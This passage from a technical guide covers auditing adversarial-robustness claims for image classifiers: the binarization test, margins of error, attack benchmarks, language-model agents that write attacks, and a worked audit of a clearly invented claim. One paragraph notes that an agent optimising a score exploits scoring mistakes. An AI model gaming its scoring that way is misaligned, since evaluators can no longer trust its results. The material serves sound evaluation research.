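Accuracy that stays high at very large budgets is another sign that the attack is too weak. With an ℓ∞ budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every CIFAR-10 image into the same plain grey square, so a defence that always answers can be right on only about 10% of images. A defence that may reject inputs could do better by rejecting the grey square. At 255/255 rejection no longer helps, because the attacker can turn any image into a clean image of another class, and a fixed defence that accepts that image when it is genuine will also accept it from an attacker. If a fixed defence still scores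 60% at this budget, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

The half-radius check gives a similar warning at ordinary budgets, although it doesn't apply directly to defences that adapt.

### Planting an error that the attack should find

These signs appear only if something has gone visibly wrong. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a direct test of the attack. It plants an adversarial image in a modified network, and is called the binarization test because that network has only two classes. Palumbo and colleagues later used the test on TLDR.

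For each clean image, the test works as follows:

1. Generate many images well inside the perturbation budget, and one or more at its edge.
2. Run them all through the network up to its last layer, which stays unchanged until this point.
3. Train a new last layer to put the clean image and the inner images in one class and the edge images in the other. Skip the clean image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
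4. Attack the new classifier, starting from the clean image, with the method used in the original evaluation.

Every edge image is within the budget and has a different label from the clean image, so there is an adversarial example for the attack to find. Zimmermann and colleagues count the test as passed if the attack finds one for at least 95% of the clean images tested.

Zimmermann and colleagues also try random perturbations, because the test may be too easy. Suppose the "image" is the number 0, the budget is 1, and the new classifier changes its label above 0.9. A random guess between −1 and 1 succeeds 5% of the time, but at least one of twenty guesses succeeds 64% of the time. An attack that passes such a test may not be much better than guessing. Adding inner images usually makes the test harder, and adding edge images makes it easier. They recommend starting with the hardest version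 and relaxing it until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random guessing does much worse.

A defence with a detector needs two tests. The regular test uses edge images that the detector accepts, so the attack has to change the label without triggering a rejection. But a detector built for the original task may reject very few inputs in the new task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted test therefore uses edge images that the detector rejects, and the attack succeeds only if it changes the label and triggers a rejection. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both tests.

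Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and eleven of the original evaluations failed. Two of those eleven defences had not been broken before. In the evaluation of the first, the original attack found the planted image only 4% of the time because the designers had let the network's batch normalisation statistics change during the attack and had run only 20 steps. With the statistics frozen and 75 steps, the attack always found the planted image, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to about 1%. The second defence was a detector, but its designers had attacked only the classifier. Their attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

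Two faulty evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved each image away from the label the model predicted, even when that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this flaw because the modified classifier is always right on the clean image. In the other evaluation, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. On four defences, even the later attacks that broke them failed the test. An attack that fails therefore probably misses some errors, but the errors it does find are still valid.

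### The test applied to TLDR's attack

The table gives Palumbo and colleagues' full results for PGD with L_REJ, as ranges over three settings with 512 trials each.

| Test | MNIST, attack | MNIST, random | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 93.5–95.3% | 39–45% | 97.3–97.6% | 81–82% |
| Inverted | 98.1–100% | 38–45% | 93.8–97.1% | 78–81% |

The attack missed the 95% mark in two of the three regular tests on MNIST and in one inverted test on CIFAR-10. With 512 trials, a rate near 95% is uncertain by about two percentage points, so these narrow misses are weak evidence. The high success of random guessing on CIFAR-10 is a bigger problem, and Palumbo and colleagues had little room to reduce it by adding inner images, because they had already used about as many as the network's last layer could separate. The MNIST results are more informative because the attack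 succeeded more than twice as often as guessing.

They also had to change the loss for the test, because it measured distance from the original network's decision boundary rather than the modified one's. In the inverted test, the attack sought rejection instead of avoiding it, and it did badly without extra changes. The results therefore support the general approach more than the exact attack that produced TLDR's headline figures.

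The test doesn't cover transductive defences, because retraining on the attacker's batch could remove the planted error. The test also uses a separate two-class network for each planted error, while a transductive defence uses one network for the whole batch.

Zimmermann and colleagues encourage designers to write their own tests for unusual defences. For a transductive defence, a good first test would be a small problem with a known answer, such as the four-point example on which GMSA fails. An attack that fails such a test may still work on images, but its designers should be able to explain why.

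### Allow for the number of images

Even a perfect attack gives an uncertain figure if the evaluator tests only some of the images. If p is the measured accuracy and n the number of independently chosen images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of sampling error for a robust accuracy of 82% on 1,000 images is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1000) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points either way. It would be 4.7 points on 256 images and 0.8 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000.

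A small sample is enough to show a large effect. For JPEG compression on 60 web pages, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* gives non-overlapping intervals of 28.3% to 51.7% under an attacker who doesn't know the defence and 1.7% to 16.7% under one who does.

Comparing two models on the same images can give a smaller margin of error than combining their separate margins. Suppose the defence scores 82% and the static model 80% on the same 1,000 images. If the defence alone is correct under attack on 50 images and the static model alone on 30, the margin of error on the two-point difference is about 1.7 points. If the counts are instead 150 and 130, the margin is 3.3 points and the gain may be due to chance. Papers should therefore report how many images each model gets right that the other gets wrong.

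The formula accounts only for random variation in which images the evaluator picked. If the attack is weak, the paper could report 82%, give or take 2.4 points, when the true robust accuracy is 5%. The formula also leaves out random variation between training runs. When one retrained network labels all 1,000 images, a lucky training run helps on many of them at once, so the evaluator also needs to repeat the training.

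### Benchmarks for attacks

Much of this work is slow and repetitive, and researchers have tried to standardise or automate it.

*AttackBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that grades attacks instead of defences. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results for 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same limit on computation for every attack. For each network, the benchmark finds the lowest accuracy that any attack achieves at each perturbation size. An attack scores 100% if it reduces accuracy to this level at every size, and scores lower the further accuracy stays above it.

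The most useful finding for an auditor is that a good attack can be badly implemented. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A paper that reports APGD results should therefore name the library, version and settings.

The benchmark can't show that an attack is reliable against defences that reject inputs or adapt at test time. It covers only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, and it scores them against the best result any of them achieved. If they all failed on a network in the same way, they would all score highly.

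### Attacks written by AI agents

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language-model agents could do the expert's job. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones written for teaching. Each agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed images within the budget. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on the clean images.

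In the first version of the study, the best agent succeeded on 11 of the 51 published defences. Half of its 40 failures came at the first step, getting the defence to run in a usable form, which is a problem with software rather than with attacks. Nine more came when the agent tried to make the defence differentiable, nine when it tried a one-step attack, and two when it moved on to PGD. People struggle with the first step too. Carlini and colleagues could run the defences from only 46 of the 211 papers with public code that they started from.

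The conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports better results, with an ensemble of agents breaking 37% of the published defences and 87% of the teaching ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named for the published defences, broke 30% of them, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. Models have improved much since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

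Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), they started from more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models and produced better ones. *Claudini* proposes such automated searches as the minimum test for any new defence. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human experts still routinely beat language-model defences that had withstood automated attacks. Neither result is about image classifiers that reject inputs or retrain at test time.

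Automated attacks are most useful when they succeed, because anyone can run the resulting images through the defence and count the errors. When an agent fails, the defence may be robust or the agent may have searched badly, and evaluators have the same difficulty with their own attacks. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the agent never found a remedy when the gradients pointed in a useless direction, which is what happens with many test-time defences.

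People also still need to decide how attacks are scored. An agent that optimises a score will exploit any mistake in the scoring, such as counting rejected clean images as successes. The benchmark's threshold for success is too high for an audit. If a defence has 90% clean accuracy and reports 82% under attack, an agent that lowered the 82% to 50% would disprove the claim, but the benchmark would count the attack as a failure.

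### Auditing an invented claim

Suppose a paper reports 82% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a defence that updates its normalisation parameters on each batch and rejects images when its confidence is low. The evaluation used only AutoAttack, on 1,000 images. These numbers are invented.

The auditor first needs to know which model AutoAttack was run on. The code shows that the designers attacked the static model and then submitted the resulting images to the defence. The static model has 88% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, so AutoAttack returned 720 images unperturbed: 120 that the static model already mislabelled and 600 on which the attack failed. The auditor then counts the defence's outputs.

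| Images AutoAttack returned | Number | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed, static model right | 600 | 560 | 30 | 10 |
| Unperturbed, static model wrong | 120 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Perturbed | 280 | 60 | 110 | 110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 630 | 190 | 180 |

The reported 82% comes from counting the 630 correct labels and all 190 rejections as successes. But 80 of the rejected images were unperturbed, and rejecting those should count as an error. This correction lowers the score to 74% without any new attack.

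Next, the auditor runs the defence on the clean batch. The defence labels 81% of the images correctly, rejects 11% and mislabels 8%. Under this measure, robust accuracy would be 81% even if the attacker did nothing, so the reported 82% can't be right.

The auditor then gives the static model a confidence threshold that also rejects 11% of clean images, and attacks it with a rejection-aware loss. The static model scores 64%, which the adaptive defence has to beat. The remaining attacks target the full defence, and the auditor scores each one on complete batches.

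| Attack on the full defence | Score |
|---|---|
| Transferred AutoAttack, scored correctly | 74% |
| Square Attack on the auditor's own copy | 73% |
| Transferred APGD, every image perturbed, high confidence | 70% |
| White-box attack through the update, rejection-aware loss | 67% |
| GMSA with a rejection-aware loss | 65% |

The defence adapts to the batch, so the auditor can't combine the attacks' results image by image and instead reports the lowest robust accuracy, 65%. With 1,000 images the margin of error is about three points, so the one-point difference from 64% is too small to show that adaptation helps. The attacks that take more of the defence into account do better, which is at least reassuring.

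The 65% is still only an upper bound. The auditor can freeze the network after one update and run both forms of the binarization test on it. This checks the rejection-aware loss but not the simulation of the update. Running the attack with more rounds, steps and restarts would show whether the score is still falling. If the rules let the attacker reorder the data, the auditor should also try batches sorted by class, which hurt DENT. The half-radius check would have helped little with the original claim, because 82% is plausible for the best current classifier at 4/255.

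Different results could have made 82% believable. The defence would need to label clearly more than 82% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy under the strongest attacks would have to level off near 82% as the auditor gave them more computation. The same attacks would have to find the errors in test problems where the answer is known. If the static model with a threshold still scored 64%, the designers would have to explain the other 18 points. Private randomness might account for some of them, and the auditor could measure how many by attacking the frozen network directly. The best evidence would then come from an independent team that had the code and tried but failed to break the defence.
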